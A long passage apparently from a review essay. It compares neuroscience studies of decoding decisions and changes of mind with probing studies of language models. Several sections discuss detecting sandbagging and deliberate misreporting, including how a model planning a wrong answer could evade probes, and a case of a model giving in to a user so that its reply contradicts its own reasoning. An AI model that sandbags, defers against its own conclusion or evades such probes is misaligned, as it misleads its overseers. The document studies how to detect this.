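Most of these results are compatible if the signals for the choice and the movement are strongest in different brain areas. MEG covers the whole brain, so it can detect signals from areas that Wang and colleagues did not record. They suspect that the missing colour signal was in the prefrontal cortex. They also cite experiments in which neurons in the parietal cortex and in a deeper structure that controls eye movements signalled a judgement before the monkey knew how to report it.

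Location can't be the whole explanation, because a 2025 study decoded a choice from human premotor cortex itself. In *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* (Esmeyer, Schmidt and Blankenburg, 2025), 24 people compared the rates of two flickering lights and decided whether one was higher or lower. Two seconds later they saw a triangle pointing up for "higher" or down for "lower", and had to report whether it matched their decision. The sides of the "match" and "mismatch" targets also varied, so nobody could plan a particular button press while deciding. Premotor activity during those two seconds still predicted whether people had chosen "higher" or "lower". The result held when the researchers randomly discarded trials to balance the button presses and task rules, repeated this 100 times, and averaged the results.

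Esmeyer and colleagues suggest that premotor cortex encodes a decision whenever people know which body part they will use, even if they don't know the exact movement. Their participants always answered with the right hand. But Wang's monkeys also knew which arm they would use, and could even anticipate the two target locations, so this can't explain the difference between the two studies.

The recording method is a more plausible explanation. Wang and colleagues measured the firing of individual neurons. fMRI measures changes in blood flow, which reflect the combined activity of a very large number of neurons and depend on the signals arriving in an area as well as the firing of neurons there. A choice signal reaching premotor cortex from elsewhere could therefore appear in a scan even if few premotor neurons fired differently.

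Blood-flow recordings from ferrets suggest something similar. In *Premotor cortex hemodynamic responses primarily reflect perceptual rather than specific motor aspects of decision making*, Boucher, Shamma and Boubenec (2026) trained two ferrets to lick a spout after some sounds and hold back after others. The ferrets were thirsty, and one licked after 63% of the easy sounds that called for holding back, the other after 49%. On these easy-sound mistakes, premotor blood flow resembled the pattern for correctly holding back. After difficult sounds, which the ferrets were more likely to have misheard, blood flow on mistaken licks looked more like the pattern for correct licks. So the signal seems to have followed what the animal heard more closely than what it did. This is an inference from averages, since the researchers could not tell which sounds a ferret had misheard.

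Boucher and colleagues also cite recordings of single neurons in ferret premotor cortex that responded to the meaning of a sound, so method is less likely to be the only explanation. These studies also differ in species, training and the kind of judgement.

Changing the mapping between choice and movement may also change the decision. Thothathri, Talluri and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Choice from Motor Response Reduces Choice-History Effects*, compared fixed and varying mappings in data from eight monkeys. Past choices biased new ones less when the mapping varied. Separating choice from response in order to measure the choice may therefore slightly change the decision process.

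### Imminent emission in language models

Before writing each token, a language model has to compute which token to write, much as a person prepares a hand movement. The word or option it is about to write is its *imminent emission*. While reasoning, a model often names several options, including ones it will reject, and its activations just before each name must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe for the answer may be detecting this information.

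Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this by training two probes at the same token. One predicts the option the model is about to name, and the other predicts its final answer. The probes have the same design but learn separate weights. The researchers used synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers and kept only those the model went on to solve. They probed the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one. The next name and the final answer always differ at that token, so a probe can't predict one by detecting the other.

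They summarise the result as the *emission gap*:

gap = [Acc(M) − 1/(K − 1)] − [Acc(F) − 1/K]

M is the option about to be named, F is the final answer, Acc is a probe's accuracy on puzzles it was not trained on, and K is the number of candidates. Each bracket subtracts the score a probe could get without the relevant information. For the final answer, that is the score from guessing, which is 1/5 with five candidates. For the next name it is 1/4, because the next name at these tokens is always a wrong candidate, and a probe could reach 1/4 just by learning to avoid the right answer. K varies between puzzles, so the researchers average the subtracted terms.

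For Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, the probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time across 353 puzzles, against a baseline of 23.4%. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against a baseline of 18.6%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between the two probes' improvements over baseline is (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70. For Llama-3.1-8B, from a different developer, the gap was 0.575.

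Results from the same model show how this could mislead someone who trains only the usual kind of probe. A probe for the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B first wrote the answer in its conclusion. Its accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before the answer and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after. If the model had settled on an answer and was still representing it internally, there would be no obvious reason for the signal to fade so soon after the model wrote it.

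Han and colleagues checked their result by training the probe for the next name on shuffled labels, and by applying the method at a random token where the model was not about to name anything. In both cases, accuracy fell to around the baseline. The pattern also held at every layer they tested from layer 20 to layer 32, the last, so it is not specific to the point where the model converts its activations into a word. Neither probe worked at layer 16.

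They also checked whether the final-answer probe was too weak. They added the activation pattern for the right candidate to the model's activations and trained the probe again. It found the planted answer 97.5% of the time at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, and 24.9% at a thirtieth, compared with 22.1% on the unaltered activations. The probe could therefore have missed a real signal only if the signal was weaker than a thirtieth of full strength or took a different form.

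A probe applied before any reasoning was at chance on these puzzles, so the model probably works out the answer as it writes. If so, there may have been no final answer for the final-answer probe to detect, and the other probe's near-perfect decoding of a candidate does not mean that the model favours that candidate. The result of an exploratory test is consistent with this. The researchers replaced the layer-20 activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The model then wrote the second name 70% of the time, but its eventual answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they replaced nothing. They point out that the 70% result is close to inevitable, since they had copied over everything the model needed to write the second name.

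### A case where the final answer dominates

The same comparison gave the opposite result on multiple-choice exam questions. Han and colleagues gave these to Qwen3-8B and used a stronger probe, like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, that pools activations from all the text so far. They tested it throughout the reasoning, wherever the next option letter the model mentioned differed from its final answer. Over 467 questions, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next letter beat its own baseline by 23.

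This comparison somewhat favours the final answer, because the final answer stays the same throughout a response while the next letter keeps changing. But the final-answer probe clearly detected information about the model's final answer, since it scored 40 points above its baseline before the model had mentioned any letter. It was also not just predicting the correct answer. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe's output matched the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer only 12% of the time.

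The model, the task, the tokens and the probe all changed between the two experiments, so it is unclear which of them reversed the result. The change of model is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Qwen3.5-4B, which had shown the large emission gap on the puzzles, also favoured the final answer in an exploratory run on the exam questions. The researchers tried to complete the comparison by using the stronger probe on the puzzles, but the version for the next name failed to learn. They rightly do not treat this failure as evidence that the information was missing.

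The difference in tasks seems the most likely reason. A model can often recall the answer to an exam question immediately, as the forced answers in *Reasoning Theater* suggested, whereas the puzzles need several steps. If so, a probe may detect an early decision on one question and the word the model is about to produce on the next. Training both probes at the same token is an easy way to tell which it detected.

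Passing this check does not show that a probe can detect lies, because its labels are still the model's reports. If Qwen3-8B had been sandbagging, the probe could have predicted the false answer well in advance. The emission gap separates the eventual report from the next word, but separating the report from the decision requires something closer to the delayed mapping.

### Revealing the answer format late

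A researcher could give a model the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with the options Canberra and Sydney but no letters, record its activations, and only then add a line that assigns A and B. The recording cannot depend on letters that the model has not yet read. The researcher can also continue from that point twice, once with Canberra as A and once with Canberra as B. If the model picks Canberra both times, it writes each letter once. A probe that predicts the letter from the recording makes the same prediction both times, so it scores exactly 50%. Brain researchers can only approximate this balance over many trials, because they can't replay the same moment with the letters swapped.

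The researcher can also use the two continuations to check the labels. If the model switches from Canberra to Sydney when the letters are swapped, it either had not decided or is biased toward one letter, so the researcher should not label that recording with either city. Reordering the options would reveal a similar bias toward a position, and is also a way to look for sandbagging using only a model's answers.

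Assigning the answer letters late doesn't help if the model then writes "Canberra", because the probe may be detecting that word. As with the triangle in the flicker experiment, the researcher can instead wait until after recording to propose either Canberra or Sydney and ask whether the proposal is right. A model that has settled on Canberra should say yes to half of the proposals and no to the other half, so neither the proposed city's name nor the word "yes" correlates with the decision.

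Han and colleagues' puzzles partly separate the decision from preparation of the response. Each candidate appears at a random place in the list and the model answers with a name, so an option's position doesn't reveal the answer. But the form of the answer is fixed from the start, and the name is both the model's choice and its response. Their attempts with lettered options had another problem, which is that models tend to discuss A, B, C and D in that order, making the next letter partly predictable regardless of which option they favor. In a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a probe trained on shuffled labels still scored 43% where they had expected 33%, so they set aside an otherwise large emission gap. Reassigning the letters would not fix this, since the model could still go through them in the same order every time, so the baseline has to account for that order.

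Dingeto separated the correct option from the upcoming response in another way, by telling models to answer wrongly. This method doesn't require changing the format, but it works only when the model follows the instruction, and it doesn't show whether a model behaves the same way when it answers wrongly without being told to.

If the answer format is revealed late, a model may not decide until it appears, as the slower of Wang's monkeys illustrates. When a probe finds no decision before then, the model may be undecided, or the probe may have failed to read its decision. Forcing the model to answer as soon as the format appears could help, since a model that gives the same city under every format probably had what it needed beforehand.

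The delay also doesn't prevent a model from planning a lie. A model that intends to answer wrongly can choose Sydney before it sees any letters, so a probe might read "Sydney" even in a perfectly balanced experiment. The probe would also have to output the correct answer, Canberra, when the model knows it but deliberately answers wrongly.

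## Changes of mind and the moment of commitment

Even a decoder that detects only the decision shows what it was at a single moment. If a model favours Canberra halfway through its reasoning and then writes "Sydney", it may be lying, or it may have changed its mind. To tell these apart, researchers need to know how often decisions ordinarily reverse and when they stop reversing. Neuroscientists have studied both questions, mostly with decisions that take a second or two.

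### Accumulating evidence to a bound

In a typical experiment, a monkey or a person watches a patch of dots. Some of the dots move together to the left or right while the rest jump about at random. A single glimpse is unreliable, so the viewer has to combine many. In the version for rats, a loudspeaker on each side plays clicks, and the rat earns water by turning towards the side that played more.

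The standard account of such decisions is *evidence accumulation*. The brain keeps a running total of the evidence, and the decision becomes final when the total reaches a bound. DePasquale, Brody and Pillow (2024), in *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions*, fitted a model of this kind to rats. In simplified form, the total changes at each step like this:

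new total = old total + λ × old total + click + noise

A click from the right counts as +1 and a click from the left as −1. Suppose λ and the noise are zero and the bounds are at +3 and −3. The clicks right, right, left, right, right take the total to 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3, so the rat commits to the right on the fifth click. If the next five clicks all come from the left, there have been six left clicks and four right clicks, but the rat still turns right.

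The constant λ determines how a click's effect on the total changes over time. If λ is −0.1, the total loses a tenth of its value at each step, so a click keeps only 35% of its effect after ten steps and the latest clicks matter most. If λ is +0.1, a click's effect grows to 2.6 times its original size over the same period, and the earliest clicks matter most. The noise shifts the total randomly, which is one reason it can spend a while on one side of zero and finish at the opposite bound. In this model, crossing zero is a change of mind and reaching a bound is *commitment*, after which further evidence no longer alters the decision.

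### Changes of mind in hand movements

Resulaj and colleagues (2009), in *Changes of mind in decision-making*, found that people can reverse a decision during a movement. Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, describe how the hand starts towards one target, then turns partway and ends at the other, often correcting a mistake.

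The usual explanation is that what the eye sees takes time to affect the decision, so the last glimpses of the dots have not yet counted when the hand starts to move. In the model, the total evidence therefore keeps changing after it reaches the first bound. If it then reaches a second bound on the other side, the hand changes direction.

Late evidence can't be the only cause, though. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence* (2020), Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues told eleven people to wait until the dots had vanished before moving a computer mouse to their answer. People still reversed on 3% of trials, and 72% of those reversals came more than 450 milliseconds after the dots had gone, which is probably too late for unprocessed evidence to have caused them. The reversals mostly followed slow first responses, whereas earlier studies had linked changes of mind to fast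 ones. Atiya and colleagues propose that a signal of uncertainty boosts both options equally, reopening the competition between them. If they are right, a decision can reverse without any new information, which matters for language models because they usually have the whole question before they start to reason.

### Changes of mind without any movement

A decoder can look for changes of mind that never show up in movement. In *Dynamics of Neural Population Responses in Prefrontal Cortex Indicate Changes of Mind*, Kiani, Cueva and colleagues (2014) recorded 100 to 250 signals at a time from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys watched moving dots for 800 milliseconds, waited for a cue, and then looked at one of two targets. From the recorded signals, the decoder computed the log odds of one target over the other at each moment. Just before the cue, the log odds matched the monkey's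 choice 86% of the time. On most trials, they moved away from zero and stayed on one side, but on a minority they crossed to the other side while the monkey sat still.

A crossing could be a real change of mind or an error by the decoder, so Kiani and colleagues checked whether the crossings had three properties that earlier work on behaviour and models of decisions had led them to expect:

- They should be more frequent when the evidence is weak, because contrary evidence is then more common.
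- They should go from the wrong target to the right one more often than the reverse, because they draw on evidence that the first decision did not use.
- They should become rarer as the monkey waits, because it is increasingly likely to have committed.

The crossings had all three, but an imperfect decoder could produce much the same pattern. When the evidence is weak or the trial has just begun, the decision variable lies close to zero, and a small error can change its sign. Decoder errors can even make the crossings look like corrections. Suppose a monkey settles on the right target in 80% of trials and never reconsiders, while the decoder reads its decision correctly 76% of the time early in the wait and 87% of the time late. The decoder will point to the right target on 66% of trials early and 72% late, so its crossings will correct more mistakes than they introduce, even though the monkey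 never changed its mind.

The 76% and 87% in this example are the decoder's actual accuracies for the shortest and longest waits. They come from a better check, which uses trials with short waits as stand-ins for long ones that ended early, as in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues. The decoder predicted the choices on these short trials far better than chance, so many early readings on long trials were probably also correct. But with an error rate of 24%, no single crossing is convincing. Peixoto and colleagues (2021) later tested individual readings by ending the trial when the decoder's output indicated a change.

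### Rules for counting a change

Kiani and colleagues counted every change of sign, a lenient rule that they chose so as not to miss real reversals. They report that stricter rules gave fewer changes but the same three regularities. The number of changes itself depends heavily on the rule. Suppose a decoder gives these ten readings, 25 milliseconds apart, as log odds of left over right:

+0.4, −0.3, +0.8, +2.4, +2.6, −2.2, +2.1, −0.7, −2.5, −3.1

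A log odds of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%. The table applies four rules to the series.

| What counts as a change of mind | Number of changes |
|---|---|
| Any change of sign | 5 |
| A swing from beyond 2 on one side to beyond 2 on the other | 3 |
| The same, with at least two readings in a row beyond 2 on each side | 1 |
| The same, with at least three readings in a row beyond 2 on each side | 0 |

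DePasquale and colleagues used another rule. The decision variable had to stay on one side for at least 50 milliseconds before the crossing and on the other side for at least 50 milliseconds after it, and to exceed 2 in size at some point in that window. This series has no change of mind under that rule. The final move to the right doesn't qualify because the decision variable had been on the left for only one reading beforehand.

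None of these counts is the true one. A sensible way to choose a counting rule is to test it on trials where changes of mind should be rare, as Kaufman and colleagues did with forced choices.

The number of changes of mind detected also depends on the brain region recorded. DePasquale and colleagues applied their rule to three regions of the rat brain. Changes of mind were common in the anterior dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and rare in the frontal orienting fields, part of the frontal cortex. This may be because, in the model fitted to the frontal region, λ was positive and the bound was low, so the first few clicks largely fixed the total. In the model fitted to the striatum, the total leaked slightly and kept changing with later clicks. However, each rat contributed recordings from only one region, and the researchers never recorded more than five neurons at once, so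 some of the difference may come from differences between the animals or from noise in small samples.

If the regions do differ, activity in one part of an animal's brain can indicate a change of mind while activity in another part does not. The animal then has no single internal decision that a better decoder could recover. A similar problem could arise with different layers of a language model.

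The timing of changes of mind also differed in the rats. The monkeys' changes became rarer during the wait, but the rats' tended to come shortly before the clicks ended, perhaps because new evidence was still arriving. The link with accuracy varied too. Rats chose correctly more often on trials with a change, Kiani's monkeys did equally well with and without one, and the people Atiya tested did worse when they changed. All three studies still found that changes corrected more errors than they caused, at least when the evidence was reasonably strong. Changes can therefore improve accuracy on trials that start badly, even if those trials end up no more accurate than the rest.

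### Commitment before the response

Most of these experiments can show that a decision did not reverse, but not that it could no longer reverse. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for the moment of commitment in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*. They recorded hundreds of neurons at a time from 12 rats performing the click task. Early in a decision, each click pushed the neural activity towards one side. Later, the activity moved mainly under its own dynamics, in a different direction, and clicks hardly affected it. Luo and colleagues suspected that this switch was commitment, and built a model to estimate when it happened on each trial.

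The model found a commitment time on 34.7% of trials. These times varied widely relative to the start and end of the clicks and to the movement that reported the choice, which sometimes came more than a second after the commitment time. So the signal was not simply a reaction to the sounds or the start of a movement. It also differed from movement planning, which often began before the first click because of a bias from earlier trials.

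If the rat commits to a choice at the estimated moment, later clicks should not affect that choice. Luo and colleagues tested this on 9,397 trials, about 17% of the total, in which the estimated moment fell well within the click sequence. Clicks before that moment influenced the rat's choice, and the influence of later clicks fell abruptly to zero. Aligning the same trials to the start of the clicks hides the drop, because commitment comes at a different time on each trial. The abrupt drop suggests commitment rather than a strong lean to one side, which would also make the rat hard to sway but should make the clicks' influence fade gradually.

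On the other trials, the rats may never have reached a bound, or the model may have failed to detect when they did. The rats' choices on those trials were less accurate and the evidence tended to be weaker, which fits the first possibility.

People also commit to a decision before they report it, while evidence is still arriving. Balsdon, Mamassian and Wyart (2021), in *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions*, first let 20 people watch a series of striped patches and answer whenever they felt ready. Later they replayed each series with at least four more patches than the person had ever watched before answering, and allowed an answer only at the end. The extra patches barely improved accuracy. The evidence up to four patches before the end predicted people's choices about as well as all the evidence did. A decoder trained on their earlier responses also detected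 preparation for the upcoming response more than a second before they made it.

The same people did use the extra patches to judge how confident they were. A brain signal linked to confidence kept following the evidence after the signal linked to the choice had weakened. This can mislead anyone decoding decisions, because the output of a decoder that picked up the confidence signal could shift towards the other option while the person honestly reported the choice they had committed to.

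### When language models settle on an answer

For language models, researchers have mostly asked when the eventual answer becomes readable and stops changing. Boppana and colleagues compared their pooled probe with a second model that read the reasoning so far and named the answer it had reached, if any. They measured how fast each one's accuracy was rising at each stage of the reasoning and averaged the difference. A value near zero means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the activations do. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on exam questions that mostly need recall and 0.012 on graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the text lagged noticeably behind the activations even on the hard questions.

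One recall question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through the four options three times. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted an answer that would be right in Python 2, then switched when the model wrote that the versions differ. This looks like a real change of mind. Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. For a 1.5-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1, a probe's predictions of the final answer on the recall questions started at around chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

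Phrases such as "wait" do not reliably mark the moments when the decision changes. Boppana and colleagues counted the steps in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90%, and 4.5% in the others. This ratio of about two to one is much weaker than their statement that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe. The timing also varied. DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe on the easier questions, while GPT-OSS's tended to come before them, and both results changed with the length of the window examined.

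Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used forced answers to follow decisions more closely. Their model, gpt-oss-20b, had to navigate a small grid, collecting a key to unlock a door on the way to a goal. At many points in its reasoning about each move, the researchers made it choose among left, right, up and down, and recorded the probability of each. Over 1,276 decisions, the favoured move changed 6.0 times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. Where the text also contained an explicit commitment, the forced choice had nearly always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens.

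Many of the six changes may have been near-ties, because the researchers took about 77 readings per decision and used the lenient rule from the table, counting any change in the most probable move, however small the margin. As in the monkeys, changes became rarer with time. The chance of one between neighbouring readings fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last. There was less sign than in the monkeys that the changes were corrections. Okcu and colleagues also asked the model factual questions about its surroundings, such as whether it held the key, and only 14 of 682 changes of preferred move coincided with a change in whether one of those answers was correct.

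### Defining commitment by the final answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, offer a stricter definition for questions with a fixed set of answers. At each token, they calculate how probable the model finds each complete answer as the next thing it writes. Call the logarithms of these probabilities S(yes) and S(no). The decision variable is

δ = S(yes) − S(no)

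If the model assigns a 2% probability to writing "Verdict: yes" next and 0.2% to "Verdict: no", then δ = ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Neither phrase is likely to come next, but "Verdict: yes" has 91% of their combined probability. This calculation needs no trained probe, although the result depends on the wording of the answers.

The commitment time is the first token before the answer at which δ favours the model's eventual answer, has a size of at least 2, and does not change sign again before the answer. If the ten readings above were values of δ, with positive values for yes, and the model then answered no, commitment would come at the ninth reading. The rule Okcu and colleagues used has no minimum size, so it would put commitment at the eighth.

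Zhang and colleagues applied the definition to a model with 4 billion parameters. When they asked whether the sum of four numbers was even, the answer appeared after about 43 tokens on average, and commitment came 17 tokens earlier. When they asked which of two sums was larger, commitment came 31 tokens before the answer. In eight of the comparisons it got wrong, the model had committed to the wrong answer before giving it, so δ tracks the answer the model will give rather than the correct one.

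Researchers can apply both definitions only in retrospect. Zhang and colleagues' definition has a more serious limitation for detecting misreports, because it counts a model as committed only if its preference matches its final answer. If a model favoured yes throughout but wrote no, this definition would find no commitment. Okcu and colleagues' rule requires only that the favoured move stop changing, so it could reveal such a mismatch. It revealed none in their experiment, because the last forced choice matched the model's actual move in every decision.

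The rat experiment used a different criterion: whether new evidence still had an effect. Okcu and colleagues ran a similar test by inserting a sentence saying that the model's second-favourite move was correct, then forcing a choice. When the suggested move differed from the model's eventual move, the model always switched to the suggestion if it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%. It still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. By the criterion used for the rats, a model with a stable, confident preference had often not committed.

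However, forcing a model to choose straight after a suggestion may exaggerate the suggestion's effect. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026), researchers inserted a false correction into the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 90 points where it already had the right answer to a maths problem. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when free to continue reasoning, compared with 94.4% without the false correction. Letting the model finish reasoning therefore seems a better test of commitment than interrupting it, at least for problems where it can check its work.

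### Whether models accumulate evidence

The comparison with brains would be closer if language models also kept a running total. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, tested whether they do, using a task much like the click task given to rats. Seven models received one letter per turn of a conversation and had to identify which of two letters had appeared more often. A standard sequence of 40 letters was split about 22 to 18.

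When the models answered directly, they did little better than guessing. The researchers estimated how much each position in the sequence affected the answer and found that the last few letters had far more influence than the rest, as they would in a leaky accumulator. When the models could reason first, every position had almost equal influence, because the models went back through the letters, wrote out intermediate counts and sometimes checked them. Xue and colleagues caution that their estimates describe how the letters affect the answer and do not measure an internal total. Still, the models apparently had no usable count until they wrote one. Unlike a rat, which has to update its total while the clicks are playing, a language model can reread all its evidence at any time.

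Wispinski and colleagues obtained a closer match with a different kind of network, which has a recurrent layer that carries information from one video frame to the next. They trained artificial agents with this network to judge moving dots for reward, then trained a decoder on the recurrent layer in the same way as for the monkeys. Changes of mind were more frequent when the dots were harder to judge, and more of them corrected errors than caused them. Agents that controlled a simulated arm also switched targets mid-reach. The researchers could read every unit in the layer exactly, so recording noise can't explain the reversals, although decoder errors still might.

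Two changes to the set-up removed the agents' ability to combine evidence. Agents without the recurrent layer seemed to wait for a single extreme frame and respond to it. Agents trained only on noise-free dots did no better on average than an ideal observer using one frame. The monkeys' pattern therefore seems to require a memory that lasts from moment to moment and practice with unreliable evidence, though it doesn't require a brain. In a language model, the written reasoning provides much of that memory, so a change of mind is more likely to follow something the model has just written, such as a recount or a note about Python 3, than a slow drift in a hidden total.

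### Ordinary changes that look like misreporting

A sandbagging model would hold the right answer and then give a wrong one, but so does an honest model that talks itself out of the right answer. Zhou and colleagues measured how often this second case happens by taking 379 points at which their small model's forced answer was correct and letting it continue four times from each. It lost the correct answer in 3.6% of continuations. If that rate held for 1,000 questions, the model would unintentionally go from a right answer to a wrong one on about 36. If it also deliberately gave wrong answers to 10 others, only 10 of the 46 suspicious cases, or 22%, would be sandbagging.

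The false-correction experiment produced the opposite mismatch. In most cases, the forced answer was wrong and the final answer was right. Someone who treated the forced answer as the model's real decision would conclude that the model had decided on one answer and reported another, when it had only recovered from a distraction.

Taking the reading closer to the report leaves the model less time to change its mind, but also makes the reading more likely to detect the words the model is about to write. Repeating the continuation may help more. In the 12 cases where the model's original reasoning lost the right answer, new continuations kept it only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% in the other cases. Honest losses therefore came mainly from problems on which the model was unstable. A model that withheld an answer on purpose would probably do so in most continuations, unless it varied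 its behaviour to avoid detection.

Some mismatches between a model's reasoning and its answer leave almost no time for a change of mind. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models questions and then challenged their answers eight times without offering new evidence. In one exchange, Qwen3-32B had correctly said where in the throat tonsil tissue is found. When the user asked, "Are you sure?", the model's reasoning went over the options again and concluded that the answer was C, but its reply gave D. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, when the model first switched to a wrong answer, its reasoning still reached the right one in about half of cases. On school maths problems, the figure was 32%. With reasoning turned off, it was 13% to 15% on the multiple-choice sets.

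Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap, but reasoning also made the model harder to sway. On their general-knowledge questions, the model gave in 12% of the time with reasoning and 30% without. Multiplying these rates by the shares above, we find that it reached the right conclusion but gave a wrong reply on about 6% of questions with reasoning and 4% without. Most of the difference between half and 13% therefore arises because the other kind of error, in which the model's conclusion was also wrong, was less common with reasoning.

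It isn't clear what produces the wrong reply. In 84% of these mismatched cases, the correct option was still the model's most probable one after the reasoning and before the answer. Some wrong replies may be chance results of sampling. Others may be deference to the user, which would be closer to deliberate misreporting. Telling the two apart would take evidence about why the model favoured the wrong letter. On the multiple-choice questions, making the reply match the conclusion of the reasoning spoiled more answers than it corrected, which Li and colleagues attribute to the user's wrong suggestion having entered the reasoning as well.

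## Testing a decoder by interrupting or altering the decision

A decoder can predict choices accurately without tracking the decision. It might detect something correlated with the choice, such as the evidence behind the decision, a sign that the question is easy, or the response being prepared. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model's answer will be correct. It also describes seven methods for choosing a direction in which to shift the model's activations, intended to make the model succeed more often. The shifts changed the outputs, but none of the seven methods consistently raised the success rate.

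Two further tests provide stronger evidence. Researchers can interrupt the process, require an immediate choice, and compare that choice with the decoder's reading at that moment. They can also alter the evidence or the internal activity and check whether the choice changes accordingly.

### Stopping the trial at a chosen reading

In *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021) tested a decoder by both interrupting and altering the decisions of two monkeys, H and F. The monkeys judged whether a patch of dots was drifting left or right, then reached for the target on that side. Electrodes in the dorsal premotor and primary motor cortex recorded activity on up to 192 channels. Every 10 milliseconds, a linear decoder fitted to earlier data computed a decision variable from the last 50 to 100 milliseconds of activity.

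Kaufman's and Kiani's groups had relied on trials that happened to end early, whereas Peixoto and colleagues used the decoder's output to time the interruption. In their first experiment, they set a threshold between 0.5 and 5. When the decision variable met the threshold for either choice, a computer removed the dots within 34 milliseconds, and the monkey had to reach immediately.

The decision variable is in log odds, so each value predicts how often the monkey should choose the indicated target:

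P = 1/(1 + e^(−DV))

At a value of 3, e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the monkey should choose that target on 95% of trials. At 0.5, it should do so on only 62%. Over 5,876 trials, the observed rates differed from the predicted ones by an average of 1.7 percentage points for monkey H and 1.9 for monkey F. This is a harder test than overall accuracy, because a decoder could predict the right target most of the time even if the size of its output were unrelated to how likely the monkey was to choose that target.

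A decoder that detected only the motion of the dots could also predict choices fairly well, because strong motion to the right produces both a high decision variable and a reach to the right. A statistical model that used only the motion on the screen predicted 74.5% of monkey H's choices and 71.5% of monkey F's. Adding the average decision variable for that strength of motion and time in the trial improved this by 2 to 3 points. Adding the actual reading when the dots vanished improved it by more than 10 points. Fluctuations within a trial therefore carried information about the choice beyond what the stimulus provided. Readings from more than 100 milliseconds before the interruption predicted the choice less well, as expected if the decision was still changing.

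### Stopping the trial after a change of mind

In the second experiment, the computer removed the dots when the decision variable had clearly favoured one target and then the other. It detected 985 such changes of mind in monkey H and 1,727 in monkey F. These changes showed the regularities that Kiani and colleagues had found, and also came earlier in the trial when the motion was stronger.

After these reversals, the average prediction error rose from 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points for monkey F and from 1.7 to 9.3 for monkey H. Monkey H chose the indicated target less often than predicted. If its shortfall at a reading of 2 equalled that average, it would have chosen the target on about 79% of trials instead of the predicted 88%. Peixoto and colleagues suggest that some aspect of the decision variable's earlier path also influenced this monkey's choices. The same reading could then correspond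 to different chances of choosing the target, depending on the path that led to it, and the formula ignores that path.

An interruption also tests only the reading after a change of mind, not the one before it. Suppose the reading goes from +2.5 to −2.5, and the monkey then reaches left. The reach supports the −2.5 reading. Researchers can't also stop the same trial at +2.5, so the evidence for that reading comes from the other experiment, in which monkeys stopped at +2.5 usually reached right.

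### Adding a pulse of evidence

The third experiment altered the decision as well as interrupting it. When the decision variable reached 1, 2, 3 or 4, the computer made slightly more of the dots move together for 200 milliseconds, to the left or right at random, and then removed all the dots. This pulse of extra motion involved 2% of the dots for monkey H and 4.5% for monkey F, weak enough that it was unlikely to make the monkeys change their strategy. Over roughly 39,000 trials, the pulses slightly biased both the decision variable and the monkeys' choices in the direction of the extra motion.

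A pulse moved the decision variable less when the variable was already high. If the brain added up evidence without limit, the same pulse should have had the same effect at a value of 4 as at 1. The weaker effect suggests that the monkey was closer to commitment at high values, or had already committed. High values also tend to come later in a trial, so the researchers examined value and timing separately. Pulses still had less effect at higher values among trials of similar length, and less effect later on among trials with similar values. This fits a commitment bound that falls over time.

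The pulses changed what the monkeys saw and did not act directly on the recorded neurons, so another brain area may have made the decision that both the decision variable and the arm followed. Peixoto and colleagues call their decision variable "only a proxy for the actual decision state", because they sampled relatively few neurons over short periods and the real mechanism is unlikely to be strictly linear. The decoder may also have tracked the planned reach, as Wang's results from premotor cortex suggest.

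### Forcing a model to answer before it reasons

Forced answering is the closest equivalent to removing the dots. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* applied it to a 32-billion-parameter model that forecasts news events. The researchers gave the model its usual question and articles, followed by an empty reasoning section and the start of an answer. As mentioned earlier, the forced answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer 67% of the time on the main test questions. On two sets of less familiar questions, it matched 64% and 56% of the time.

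The model's stated confidence was nearly the same whether or not it had reasoned. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points on the main test. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the right answer in 4% of cases and to the same wrong answer in 72%.

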